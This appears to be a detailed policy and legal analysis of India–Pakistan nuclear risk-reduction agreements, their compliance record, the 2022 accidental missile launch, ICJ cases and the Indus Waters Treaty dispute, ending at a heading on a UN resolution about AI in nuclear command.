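The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other site with nuclear material "in any form". This phrase seems broad enough to cover warhead stores, although neither country admitted to having nuclear weapons at the time. Each country must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its sites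 every 1 January, and whenever these change. The agreement has no end date or withdrawal clause. It entered into force on 27 January 1991, according to the High Commission of India in Islamabad's *Exchange of list of Nuclear installations between India and Pakistan* (2016).

The agreement does not cover nuclear command posts that hold no nuclear material. If the offices of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division near Nur Khan air base hold none, India could have aimed a missile at them in May 2025 without breaching the agreement. An accident like the one General Chauhan described at the Kirana Hills is not a breach either, because the ban covers only actions "aimed at" causing damage.

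It is less clear whether the agreement protects a site its owner has left off the list. The agreement defines an installation without reference to the lists, but the Indian High Commission describes the lists as naming the sites "to be covered under the Agreement". Studies cited in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) find that the lists are incomplete and leave out newly built facilities. Since neither country publishes its list, outsiders do not know whether Pakistan ever listed anything at the Kirana Hills.

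It is also unclear whether the agreement covers cyberattacks. The word "attack" appears only in its title, and the phrase "any action" in its text could include breaking into a reactor's control system. But the negotiators were thinking of air strikes, and either government could argue that they never meant to cover anything else.

### The 1991 rules for aircraft, exercises and ships

On 6 April 1991, after a year of unrest in Kashmir had brought relations close to collapse, the foreign secretaries signed two more agreements in New Delhi. Under the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft and armed helicopters, must stay at least 10 km from the other country's airspace, or 5 km if flying from one of eight named bases near the border. Unarmed transport aircraft may fly as close as 1 km. Each side must also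 give notice of air exercises near the border.

Article 1 requires that any accidental violation be investigated promptly and that the other air force's headquarters receive the results "without delay" through diplomatic channels. Under Article 5, which covers emergencies, designated authorities "should" contact each other by the quickest means available and should report urgent matters of flight safety over the telephone line between the two army headquarters.

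India relied on this agreement in August 1999, after its fighters shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft near the coast of Gujarat. Reuters' *India says Pakistan violated airspace accord* reports that India said the aircraft had come 10 km into Indian airspace, while Pakistan said it had never left its own. Even if the aircraft stayed in Pakistani airspace, it could have broken the 10 km rule, but nothing in the agreement allows either country to shoot down an aircraft for coming too close.

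The other agreement signed that day requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major military exercises, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). Article 10 of the agreement requires the two navies' warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart in international waters. On 15 September 2026, an Indian and a Pakistani naval vessel collided in the northern Arabian Sea, the first direct military encounter between the two countries since May 2025. India told reporters there was no major damage.

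India and Pakistan each accused the other of breaching Article 10. According to India, a Pakistani ship sped towards an Indian vessel on routine surveillance and manoeuvred unsafely (Open Magazine, *Why a 1991 India-Pakistan pact is back in focus*, 2026). According to Pakistan, the destroyer INS Kolkata had been trying for a week to enter a Pakistani exercise area and made a "dangerous" change of course (Hussain, *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation*, 2026). Because the ships collided, at least one must have broken the rule against coming within three nautical miles of the other. Neither government has released the video or tracking data that could show which one did.

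Ahmad Saeed, a retired Pakistani vice admiral, told Hussain that Article 10 sets a distance but gives no rules for manoeuvring and no procedure for investigating an incident. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 after their ships had repeatedly bumped each other. In 1999, India and Pakistan promised to conclude their own agreement on incidents at sea, but they never did.

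### The Lahore memorandum and notice of missile tests

That promise was one of eight clauses in the *Memorandum of Understanding* that the foreign secretaries signed in Lahore on 21 February 1999, nine months after both countries' nuclear tests. The two sides also agreed to discuss their nuclear doctrines, give notice of ballistic missile tests, improve their communication links and review existing measures from time to time. Each would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing unless "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

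Clause 3 deals most directly with war by mistake. Each country must notify the other immediately of any accidental, "unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could create a risk of fallout harmful to both or of nuclear war between them. Each must also take steps to make such incidents less likely to be misinterpreted.

The memorandum is probably a political commitment. It has no provisions for ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, and much of it consists of plans to negotiate binding agreements later. A lawyer could argue that it is legally binding, because clause 3 uses the language of obligation and a document's title does not decide its legal status. Experts were due to work out the details by mid-1999, but war broke out at Kargil, in Kashmir, before they could.

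When talks resumed in 2004, the two governments turned two of the Lahore promises into agreements. They signed the first in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. It covers flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. According to the signed text in India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, a country planning a test must:

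- notify the other at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window;
- issue the usual warnings to pilots and ships;
- keep the launch site at least 40 km from the border and the Line of Control;
- keep the planned impact area at least 75 km away;
- keep the missile's planned path at least 40 km away.

An unsigned copy in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012) gives 70 km for the impact area, a figure that many later accounts repeat. The notices go through the foreign ministries and High Commissions and stay confidential. The agreement renews automatically every five years, and either country can withdraw with six months' notice. The two countries fired missiles at each other in May 2025, but neither is known to have withdrawn, so the agreement should have renewed for the fourth time that October.

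The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which Pakistan had first tested less than two months before the signing. Moiz Khan, a researcher at CASS, an air power think tank in Islamabad, writes that Pakistan proposed including them in 2005 and India declined. But a Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today at the time that the limits reflected reservations on both sides.

In The Diplomat's *Looking Back at the 1999 India-Pakistan Lahore Declaration* (2022), the Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi gives one reason why extending the agreement to cruise missiles remains difficult. Pakistan intends its cruise missiles to carry nuclear warheads, while India mostly puts conventional warheads on its own. India would therefore have to report tests of conventional missiles in return for notice of Pakistani tests of nuclear ones. Pakistan might well think this fair, since its radar crews cannot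 tell which kind of warhead an Indian missile is carrying.

### The nuclear accidents agreement and its missing renewal

India and Pakistan signed the second agreement in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, days after bombs killed passengers on a train running between the two countries. The agreement was meant to address the danger that one country's weapon might explode by accident and the other might mistake this for deliberate use (Mishra and Ahmed, 2014, *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*).

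Under Article 1, each country must maintain and improve its safeguards against accidents "as it deems necessary", so each sets its own standard. Article 2 requires immediate notice of any accident relating to nuclear weapons that could create a risk of fallout harmful to both countries or of nuclear war between them. A further paragraph limits this duty to accidents that may release radiation across a border or have security implications for the other country. Under Article 3, a country must respond to such an accident in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation. The country can send the information through the hotlines or any other suitable channel.

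The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published in full by India's Ministry of External Affairs, sets a term of five years. Unlike the missile test agreement, it continues only if both countries agree to extend it. They did so in 2012, after officials recommended an extension at their first talks on nuclear measures since the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which had interrupted the talks. Dawn reported that Pakistan proposed another extension in 2017, a few weeks before the deadline, and that India accepted in a diplomatic note.

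*India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the agreement's new term as 2017–2022. The High Commission of India in Islamabad had said the previous term would end on 20 February 2017, so the new one ended on about 20 February 2022, 17 days before India's missile crashed near Mian Channu.

In May 2022 The Diplomat described the agreement as due for its third renewal that year. Both governments announced the earlier extensions, but neither is known to have announced a third. The agreement has more likely lapsed than been renewed quietly, because relations were poor in 2022 and Pakistan was demanding a joint investigation of the accident. However, the Stimson Center's 2024 review still counts it among the measures in place. If the governments did renew it, they will have to do so again by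 February 2027.

### The hotlines

Two hotlines connect senior officials in the two countries. The older one runs between the two armies' directors general of military operations. The two governments agreed in 1990 to re-establish it and in 2005 to upgrade it. In 2004, they agreed on the other line, between the foreign secretaries. According to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005), they were still planning to set it up more than a year later. A separate link, arranged in 2005, connects India's coast guard with Pakistan's Maritime Security Agency.

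The generals' line has proved useful at least once, when they used it to settle the ceasefire of May 2025, but only after four days of fighting. In 2024 the Stimson Center could find no crisis in which the foreign secretaries had used their line. In February 2019 India's national security adviser and Pakistan's intelligence chief spoke over a separate secure line.

The hotline between the foreign secretaries could help much more in the hours after an explosion than during a missile's flight. When the governments announced it, the defence analyst Rahul Bedi told AFP that it was needed because missiles take only three or four minutes to fly between the countries. This is a poor argument for a line between two diplomats. In that time, the Indian foreign secretary would have to learn of a launch, reach his counterpart and be believed, and the counterpart would then have to reach the people who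 control Pakistan's missiles.

The existing hotlines connect the wrong people for warning of an accidental launch. There is no known direct line between the organisations that manage the nuclear weapons, India's Strategic Forces Command and Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division. According to Saeed, the navies have no direct line either. Under the 1991 agreement, even urgent air matters go through army headquarters, so an Indian air force officer who learned of an accidental launch would have to involve the army before anyone could warn Pakistan.

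### How well the two countries have complied

Of their agreements on nuclear risk, India and Pakistan have most consistently kept the one to exchange lists of nuclear sites. *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites* reported that they exchanged the lists in New Delhi and Islamabad on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row. They did so even on 1 January 2002, when their armies faced each other across the border after an attack on India's parliament. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral instrument the two countries have "unfailingly implemented".

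This record shows that the lists arrive on time, but not that they are complete. According to ThePrint, neither country has any right to check them. Trust in the non-attack agreement has also wavered. On 29 May 1998, when the agreement had been in force for seven years, Pakistan warned at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it would retaliate massively if anyone attacked its nuclear installations. It had carried out its first nuclear tests the day before.

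India and Pakistan usually notify each other of missile tests, as their agreement requires. However, the Stimson Center reports that India tested a submarine-launched missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan. This looks like a breach, because the agreement covers sea-launched ballistic missiles. After India tested the long-range Agni-5, Pakistan also urged it to keep to the notice period, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Agreement on Pre-notification of the ‘Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles’*.

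The Stimson Center found that neither country reliably gives notice of tests of its shortest-range missiles, though it notes that views on this differ. The agreement does not exempt short-range missiles. In a crisis, India could easily mistake an unannounced test of one of these missiles, Pakistan's Nasr, for an attack.

The agreement may also have reduced the use of missile tests as threats. During the 2001–2002 standoff, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and Western governments. Neither country tested missiles in the aftermath of the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or the Balakot strike of 2019, though the Stimson Center avoids crediting the agreement with this restraint. It did not last. On 3 May 2025, eleven days after the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan test-fired an Abdali ballistic missile.

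Article 8 of the 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to consult at least once a year to review how it is working. Both have almost certainly been in breach of this for years, because their last expert talks on nuclear measures were in December 2012. Neither government complains, presumably because each would have to admit the same failure. Annual consultations would have given them a natural place to raise cruise missiles, late notices and the expiry of the accidents agreement.

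### Which duty India broke in March 2022

The 2022 accident is the best available test of these agreements, because India made no public statement for two days and, by Pakistan's account, did not use the hotline between the two countries' generals.

The missile test agreement did not apply, both because BrahMos is a cruise missile and because India was not planning a test. The Stimson Center argues that Pakistan could have been better prepared if the agreement had covered cruise missiles, but this is doubtful because India would not have given notice of a launch it did not intend. A wider agreement might even have made the flight look more threatening. Pakistani radar operators could at first take the object for a test, but under a wider agreement they would have known that India had not announced one.

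The accidents agreement had probably expired 17 days before the BrahMos launch. Even if it was still in force, it covered only accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and BrahMos is probably conventional. India also had a reason not to invoke it, since doing so would have implied that the missile was nuclear. Pakistan most needed to hear that the missile was not nuclear, but the agreement required nothing of India for a conventional missile.

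The non-attack agreement did not apply either, because India had not aimed at a nuclear site. The inspection of a missile unit did not require notice under the other 1991 agreement, because it was not a major exercise.

Moiz Khan argues that India violated the remaining agreement, the 1991 agreement on airspace, by failing to inform Pakistan. India could reply that the agreement covers aircraft, not missiles, because the preamble and most of the articles mention aircraft. But Article 1 refers only to "air violations", and its purpose is to stop accidental intrusions from causing alarm. An unannounced missile causes more alarm than a stray aircraft, so it is reasonable to read the agreement as covering missiles too, though a court might not accept that reading.

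If the broader reading is right, India had three duties under Article 1:

- It had to take adequate measures to prevent violations. The Air Force's own account of connectors left attached and a crew that failed to stop the launch suggests that it did not, although a single lapse does not prove that the procedures were inadequate.
- It had to investigate promptly. India did set up an inquiry within days.
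- It had to send the results to Pakistan's air force without delay. India announced the dismissals publicly after five and a half months, but it has never published the inquiry's report and is not known to have given it to Pakistan. This is the clearest failure of the three.

Article 1 requires a country to report only the results of its investigation, not the violation itself. Khan's complaint about India's silence that evening fits Article 5 better. A missile at 40,000 feet among airliners was an urgent matter of flight safety, and the article names a telephone line for such cases. But under the article the authorities "should" use the line, and drafters normally choose that word for a recommendation.

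Clause 3 of the Lahore memorandum fits the accident best. It covers any accidental or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war, whatever weapon is involved, and it requires notice "immediately". India's lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the accident could have led to war, and a war between India and Pakistan always carries some risk of nuclear use. This weakens any argument India might make that one unarmed missile in peacetime created no such risk. India broke this commitment unless the unnamed officials who said it had informed the "relevant Pakistani authorities" were right.

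India therefore most likely broke a political commitment to report the accident at once, and arguably a binding duty to share the results of its inquiry. No agreement that was clearly in force and clearly binding required India to call Pakistan on the evening of 9 March. None of the binding agreements written to prevent nuclear war covered the accidental launch of a conventional missile.

### Whether the agreements last because they ask little

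Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, considers the non-attack agreement largely symbolic. He argues that deterrence keeps India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear sites, and that satellites have made the lists unnecessary. Some critics go further and argue that exchanging coordinates could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. That objection is weak, because each country chooses what to list and a reactor is hard to hide.

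Mehmood makes the best case for the opposite view. He argues that the agreement ended the fear of preventive strikes, opened the way to the later agreements and lets both countries guard their nuclear sites with fewer air defences. He also argues that the agreement gives civilians more control, because a commander who wants to attack a nuclear site must ask the government for permission, which leaves time for diplomacy. He presumes that both armed forces program the exchanged coordinates into their weapons and plans as places not to hit.

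Such a no-strike list would be the most useful product of the agreement, and an air force that relied on targeting software could apply it without anyone having to remember it. But Mehmood offers no evidence that either country keeps one, and the events of May 2025, five months after his paper, do not show whether either does. As far as anyone can tell, India did not deliberately attack nuclear sites, yet one of its drones probably came down on the Kirana Hills. Either Pakistan had not listed the site, or India had not excluded it from the drone's search area, or the drone drifted there despite the exclusion.

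He also gives the treaty too much credit. By his own account, fears of a strike began to subside after Gandhi and Zia made their political commitment in 1985, five years before the binding treaty took effect. Pakistan's warning in May 1998 shows that the treaty did not remove the fear in a crisis.

A comparison with the Indus Waters Treaty supports the sceptics. The treaty took nine years to negotiate, according to Hindustan Times' *9 years of talks, 2 nations, one deal* (2026), and survived several wars. But it gives Pakistan a benefit that India could gain by withholding, and India suspended it the day after the Pahalgam attack. India continued to exchange the nuclear lists, which did it no harm and which it had nothing to gain by stopping.

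The non-attack agreement requires little of India and Pakistan in peacetime, but in a war it forbids attacks that a general might badly want to make. An Indian general, for instance, might want to strike a store of warheads that he believed Pakistan was about to use. Nobody knows whether the agreement would hold then, because no government has faced that choice. Its worth would be clear only if leaders had wanted to strike a nuclear site and held back because of the agreement, and no such case is public.

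The agreements also differ in how much they depend on new decisions when relations are bad. The lists have a fixed date, so officials can hand them over without seeking new approval from politicians, and refusing would be a provocation. The missile test agreement renews itself unless someone acts to end it. Both arrangements have continued through every crisis since 2005. The accidents agreement needed a fresh decision every five years, and the renewal due in a year of bad relations is unaccounted for. The consultations, which required someone to propose a meeting, stopped.

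The hotlines are the hardest case of this kind, because a call about an accident requires an official to admit a dangerous mistake to an enemy, quickly and perhaps before knowing all the facts. If Pakistan's account is right, Indian officials did not call about the accident in March 2022, even though the line was working, the countries were not at war, and a true explanation would have helped India.

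## Courts, treaties and Security Council resolutions

None of the bilateral agreements on nuclear risk gives a court the power to decide whether India or Pakistan has broken it. Wider international law also binds both states, and they have sued each other under it several times. Their most durable treaty, on the rivers they share, has been in open dispute since April 2025.

### The treaties they stand outside

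Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. India first did so in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so either could join only by giving up its weapons. India has always called this division discriminatory, and Pakistan long said it would join if India did.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. India and Pakistan are among them, and neither has signed. Each has kept a voluntary moratorium on testing since 1998.

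The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 with no nuclear-armed state as a member. India and Pakistan both declared that it does not bind them and does not contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as obligatory. They had reason to declare this because a customary rule can bind a state that never signed a treaty containing it, unless the state objected while the rule was forming.

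India and Pakistan both joined the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to report a reactor accident that may send radiation across a border, but reporting an accident with a weapon is voluntary. The convention therefore does not replace the 2007 bilateral agreement on weapon accidents if that agreement has lapsed.

### The rules that apply anyway

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. In May 2025 Pakistan invoked the Charter's self-defence article, while India claimed a right to respond to terrorism and pre-empt further attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by a militant group permits force against a state that shelters the group, so each government could describe its own strikes as lawful and the other's as aggression.

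Humanitarian law governs how states fight, whoever started the war. India and Pakistan have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions but not the 1977 protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. But customary law forbids both from deliberately attacking civilians and from causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate these rules. The judges split evenly on that passage, and the president's casting vote carried it. The passage also left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

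Pakistan can fit its doctrine into that opening more easily than India can, because Pakistan describes nuclear use as a last defence against a stronger army. The "massive" retaliation India promises for one strike on its troops would be hard to call proportionate, as would the "counter-massive" reply that Pakistan's Khalid Kidwai has promised.

Customary law also bears on the BrahMos accident. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they act against orders, so the flight very probably violated Pakistan's sovereignty. India may also have had a duty to give warning. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew of mines in its waters and did not warn the British warships that hit them. Pakistan could argue that India had the same duty once its officers knew that a missile was heading for busy air routes. Nobody has tested this argument,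 and a government has far more time to warn ships about a minefield than to warn of a missile during a seven-minute flight.

### Resolutions 1540 and 1172

The Security Council can make law for every UN member, because members agree in the Charter to carry out its decisions. It did so in resolution 1540 of April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. The resolution obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, to guard and account for related materials, and to control exports. Pakistan was on the Council and voted for it, despite arguing that the Council should not legislate for the world. India and Pakistan both then passed or tightened export laws.

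Resolution 1540 has some bearing on unauthorised use because it defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, which could include a rogue officer as well as a terrorist. But it does not regulate a government's own decisions about launch, warning and readiness.

The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1172 on 6 June 1998, a week after Pakistan's last test. It "demands" that India and Pakistan stop testing. It "calls upon" them to stop developing nuclear weapons and nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, not to deploy them, and to stop producing fissile material for weapons. If those calls were binding, India's submarine patrols and Pakistan's Nasr missile would both be unlawful.

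India dismissed the resolution as coercive and unhelpful. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement, and many lawyers treat resolutions without it as recommendations. Others cite the ICJ's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which held that a resolution can bind without Chapter VII if its wording and background show that the Council meant it to. By that standard, the demand to stop nuclear testing is arguably binding, but the other provisions probably aren't because their verbs are milder.

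The Security Council has never enforced resolution 1172. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting states, including all five permanent Council members, exempted India from their usual ban on nuclear trade with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, on Pakistan's behalf, or a permanent member friendly to India would probably veto any attempt to enforce the resolution now. General Assembly resolutions, including resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems, are not binding on states.

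### Four cases at the International Court of Justice

The ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. A state can consent through a clause in a particular treaty, or through a general declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance, usually with exceptions.

| Case | Basis claimed for jurisdiction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India v. Pakistan, 1972 (overflight ban) | Clauses in aviation treaties | Jurisdiction upheld; India lost |
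| Pakistan v. India, 2000 (aircraft shot down) | A 1928 treaty, general declarations, UN Charter | No jurisdiction, 14–2 |
| Marshall Islands v. India and v. Pakistan, 2016 (disarmament) | General declarations | No jurisdiction, 9–7 in each |
| India v. Pakistan, 2019 (Jadhav) | Protocol to the consular convention | Jurisdiction upheld; India won |

Pakistan took India to the International Court of Justice after India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft in August 1999, killing 16 people. According to the Court's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 10 August 1999* (2000), Pakistan sought a ruling that India had broken the UN Charter and customary law, and compensation for the aircraft and the victims' families. The Court did not decide these claims because it rejected every basis for jurisdiction that Pakistan put forward.

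British India had joined a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, and Pakistan argued that both successor states inherited it. The court did not decide whether they had, because India had written to the UN in 1974 that it had never considered itself a party, and the judges treated that letter as equivalent to a withdrawal.

The general declarations did not give the court jurisdiction because India's declaration excluded disputes with any state that "is or has been" a member of the Commonwealth. Pakistan called this exception obsolete and aimed at Pakistan alone. The court replied that states may choose whose cases they accept. Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented, finding that a change in the wording left no doubt that Pakistan was the target. Pakistan had left the Commonwealth in 1972, two years before India adopted that wording.

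Pakistan's last argument relied on the UN Charter and the 1972 Simla Accord, in which the two countries promised to settle their differences peacefully. The judges held that neither text gave the court jurisdiction. They reminded both governments that they were still obliged to settle the dispute in good faith, but the governments never did. India welcomed the ruling, and the Embassy of India's *Press Release on the decision of the International court of Justice* (2000) called Simla and the Lahore Declaration the "very cornerstone" of relations.

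The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against India, Pakistan and Britain went forward, because only those three had general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. India and Pakistan were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that the treaty's disarmament duty had become customary law. The court dismissed the cases because it found that no legal dispute existed on the day they were filed. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear states in general at conferences, but had not told India or Pakistan what it thought each was doing wrong. The dissenting judges thought this reasoning far too formal, since the disagreement was plain by the time of the hearings.

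India brought the Jadhav case on a different legal basis. Pakistan arrested Kulbhushan Jadhav, a former Indian naval officer, in 2016, and a military court sentenced him to death for espionage and terrorism. Pakistan refused to let Indian diplomats see him. India sued under a protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations that gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. Both countries had joined the protocol, so the case did not depend on their general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction, and India's exception for Commonwealth states did not apply.

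Pakistan argued that a 2008 bilateral agreement let each country decide on consular access in security cases. The court held that the agreement could not override the convention. By 15 votes to 1, it found that Pakistan had violated Jadhav's rights and India's, and it ordered an effective review of the conviction. It refused India's request to annul the sentence and free him. Pakistan had already stayed the execution on the court's orders. After the ruling, it let an Indian diplomat meet Jadhav, and in 2021 it passed a law allowing a civilian court to review the case. India complained that the access was neither free nor private. Even so, the court's orders led Pakistan's army to change its treatment of a man it regarded as an enemy spy.

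A nuclear agreement that the International Court of Justice could enforce would need its own jurisdiction clause. The two countries' general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction would not help, because Pakistan rewrote its declaration in 2017 to exclude national security and India kept the Commonwealth exception when it replaced its own in 2019. The Marshall Islands cases suggest also including a simple complaint procedure, so that no party can later deny that a dispute existed. India would probably refuse any jurisdiction clause, because it has insisted on bilateral settlement since the 1972 Simla Agreement. The court would also be of little help once a crisis had begun, since even in the Jadhav case, where it acted exceptionally fast, it took ten days to order a halt to the execution.

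### The Indus Waters Treaty as a test

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has most of the features a lawyer would want in a nuclear agreement. It gives India the basin's three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the use of the three western ones. The World Bank helped to negotiate it. Technical questions can go to a neutral expert, and any question can go to a court of arbitration, whose awards are "final and binding". The treaty has no exit clause, and under Article XII(4) it continues "until terminated by a duly ratified treaty" between the two governments.

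India announced on 23 April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack, that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism. Its formal letter to Pakistan the next day, reproduced in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), gave somewhat different reasons. India first cited its earlier requests to renegotiate because of population growth and the need for clean energy. It then said that terrorism had kept it from using its full rights under the treaty and that Pakistan was in breach for refusing to negotiate.

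Pakistan replied on 8 May, while the two countries were exchanging fire. It wrote that "abeyance" is not a term of international law and denied the charge of terrorism. It also offered to help set up a tribunal at once if India wanted to prove a breach, but India did not take up the offer.

A tribunal already existed for a dispute over two Indian hydroelectric projects, Kishenganga and Ratle. Pakistan had asked for it in 2016, and India had asked for a neutral expert to consider much the same questions. The World Bank started both processes in 2022. India has boycotted the tribunal ever since, arguing that its creation breached the Indus Waters Treaty. The duplication was awkward and gave India some reason to object, but the treaty lets the tribunal decide questions about its own competence, and it rejected India's objection in 2023.

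In June 2025 the tribunal held that India's announcement could not stop the proceedings, because jurisdiction depends on the situation when a case begins. It relied on the 1972 overflight case, in which the ICJ warned that a state could otherwise escape any court by declaring the treaty suspended. The tribunal did not decide at that stage whether the suspension was lawful.

The five arbitrators made that decision unanimously on 31 August 2026. India had made no submissions, so they took its arguments from official letters and statements. The table summarises the account in ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026).

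| Possible ground for suspension | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No rule lets a sovereign state suspend a treaty alone |
| Pakistan would not renegotiate | The treaty requires no such talks, and Pakistan had shown willingness |
| Pakistan obstructed Indian projects | The treaty allows objections and arbitration |
| Cross-border terrorism | Even if true, not a material breach of a treaty about rivers |
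| Changed circumstances, such as energy needs and climate | Foreseeable, not central to the bargain, or too small a change in India's duties |
| Armed conflict | None was under way, and a treaty of this type would continue in one |
| Countermeasures | India had not met the conditions |

The tribunal also restricted work at Ratle, on the Chenab river. India may not pour concrete above set levels for the dam wall and the power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* says that ruling should come in July 2027. India must also report changes to its construction schedule.

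India rejected the award the same day. Its foreign ministry said the tribunal's pronouncements, "now or in the future", would have no effect on Indian projects, according to The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*. ThePrint writes that awards bind only when both sides accept the tribunal, but the treaty's provision on final and binding awards, as the tribunal quotes it, contains no such condition. Pakistan has won on nearly every legal point but has no way to make India comply, because the treaty provides no enforcement body and the Security Council is unlikely to act as one.

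Neither side had changed its position by late 2026. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported in October that India's terms were unchanged, and at the UN in November Pakistan again rejected the suspension (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan rejects India's move to hold Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance*, 2026). Ajay Bisaria, the former Indian high commissioner, told DW that holding the treaty in abeyance gives India another way to press Pakistan over terrorism.

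Most of the water still flows to Pakistan, mainly because India can use little more of the western rivers without reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, says large-scale storage or diversion is years away. But Pakistan has already lost information from India. It told the tribunal that the Chenab's flow had swung sharply twice in May and June 2025, probably because India emptied and refilled a reservoir, and that India had not answered its request for an explanation. India had also stopped volunteering updates on construction at Ratle.

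This is a bad sign for nuclear agreements, which mostly require each side to notify the other. A government needs dams to hold back water, but it can stop sending notices the same day. Still, India kept exchanging lists of nuclear sites, since stopping would have given it no leverage. A duty to warn of an accidental launch should be no more tempting to drop, because a warning would protect the sender as much as the recipient.

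### What legal force adds without a court

Even if no judge can hear a complaint, turning a promise into a treaty requires ministries and armed services to agree on exact words and the cabinet to approve them. This safeguard is weaker in India and Pakistan, where the cabinet can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament, than in countries where the legislature must consent. The larger benefit may come afterwards, when the armed forces write the duty into standing orders. An officer who has just seen a missile launched by accident is more likely to report it across the border if his orders require it than if he has to ask whether a minister's old press statement still applies.

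A treaty gives a state more to lose if it backs out of a commitment. India wants a permanent seat on the Security Council and presents itself as a responsible nuclear power, so a ruling that it is in breach is unwelcome. The wording of its 2025 decision to hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" suggests as much, since a government indifferent to law would simply have renounced the treaty. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) calls the word ambiguous by design and quotes Naho Mirumachi, a water politics scholar who considers the treaty still legally in place. Breaking a political promise can have consequences too. India's exemption from the nuclear trade ban in 2008 rested partly on its voluntary moratorium on testing, and a test would put that trade at risk although no treaty forbids it.

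The clearest legal difference between a binding duty and a political promise is how the injured state may respond to a breach. If one country breaks a binding duty, the other may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations until the first complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and they may not involve force. If the country has broken only a political promise, the other can lawfully respond only with unfriendly acts that were already open to it, such as expelling diplomats.

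The right to respond to another state's breach by suspending one's own obligations is almost useless for most nuclear agreements. If India failed to report an accidental launch and Pakistan responded by withholding its own accident reports, Pakistan would be acting lawfully, but both countries would be in more danger. A countermeasure in another field, such as trade, would make more sense, but India and Pakistan have already cut so many ties that they have little left to suspend.

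Sceptics make the broader objection that law would not restrain a leader who believes that missiles are coming. The Indus tribunal took sixteen months to rule on the suspension, while such a leader has a few minutes to decide and would not accept the destruction of a city to avoid a finding of breach. The other side would also struggle to prove most violations, since they would take place inside secret command systems. Toby Dalton argues that deterrence is the main reason the non-attack agreement is observed, and his point applies equally to any rule about nuclear use.

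The objection is strong against a promise not to fire, but weaker against duties that apply earlier, such as detaching a missile's connectors before an inspection or telephoning a named officer within minutes of a mistake. A government can carry out these duties without having to choose between law and survival, and once it has agreed to them, it can train its crews in peacetime. The other government would still have to trust that the training had taken place.

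## The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, which calls for people to keep control of nuclear command systems that use artificial intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject. India and Pakistan abstained, although both governments hold that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

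### What the Assembly asked for

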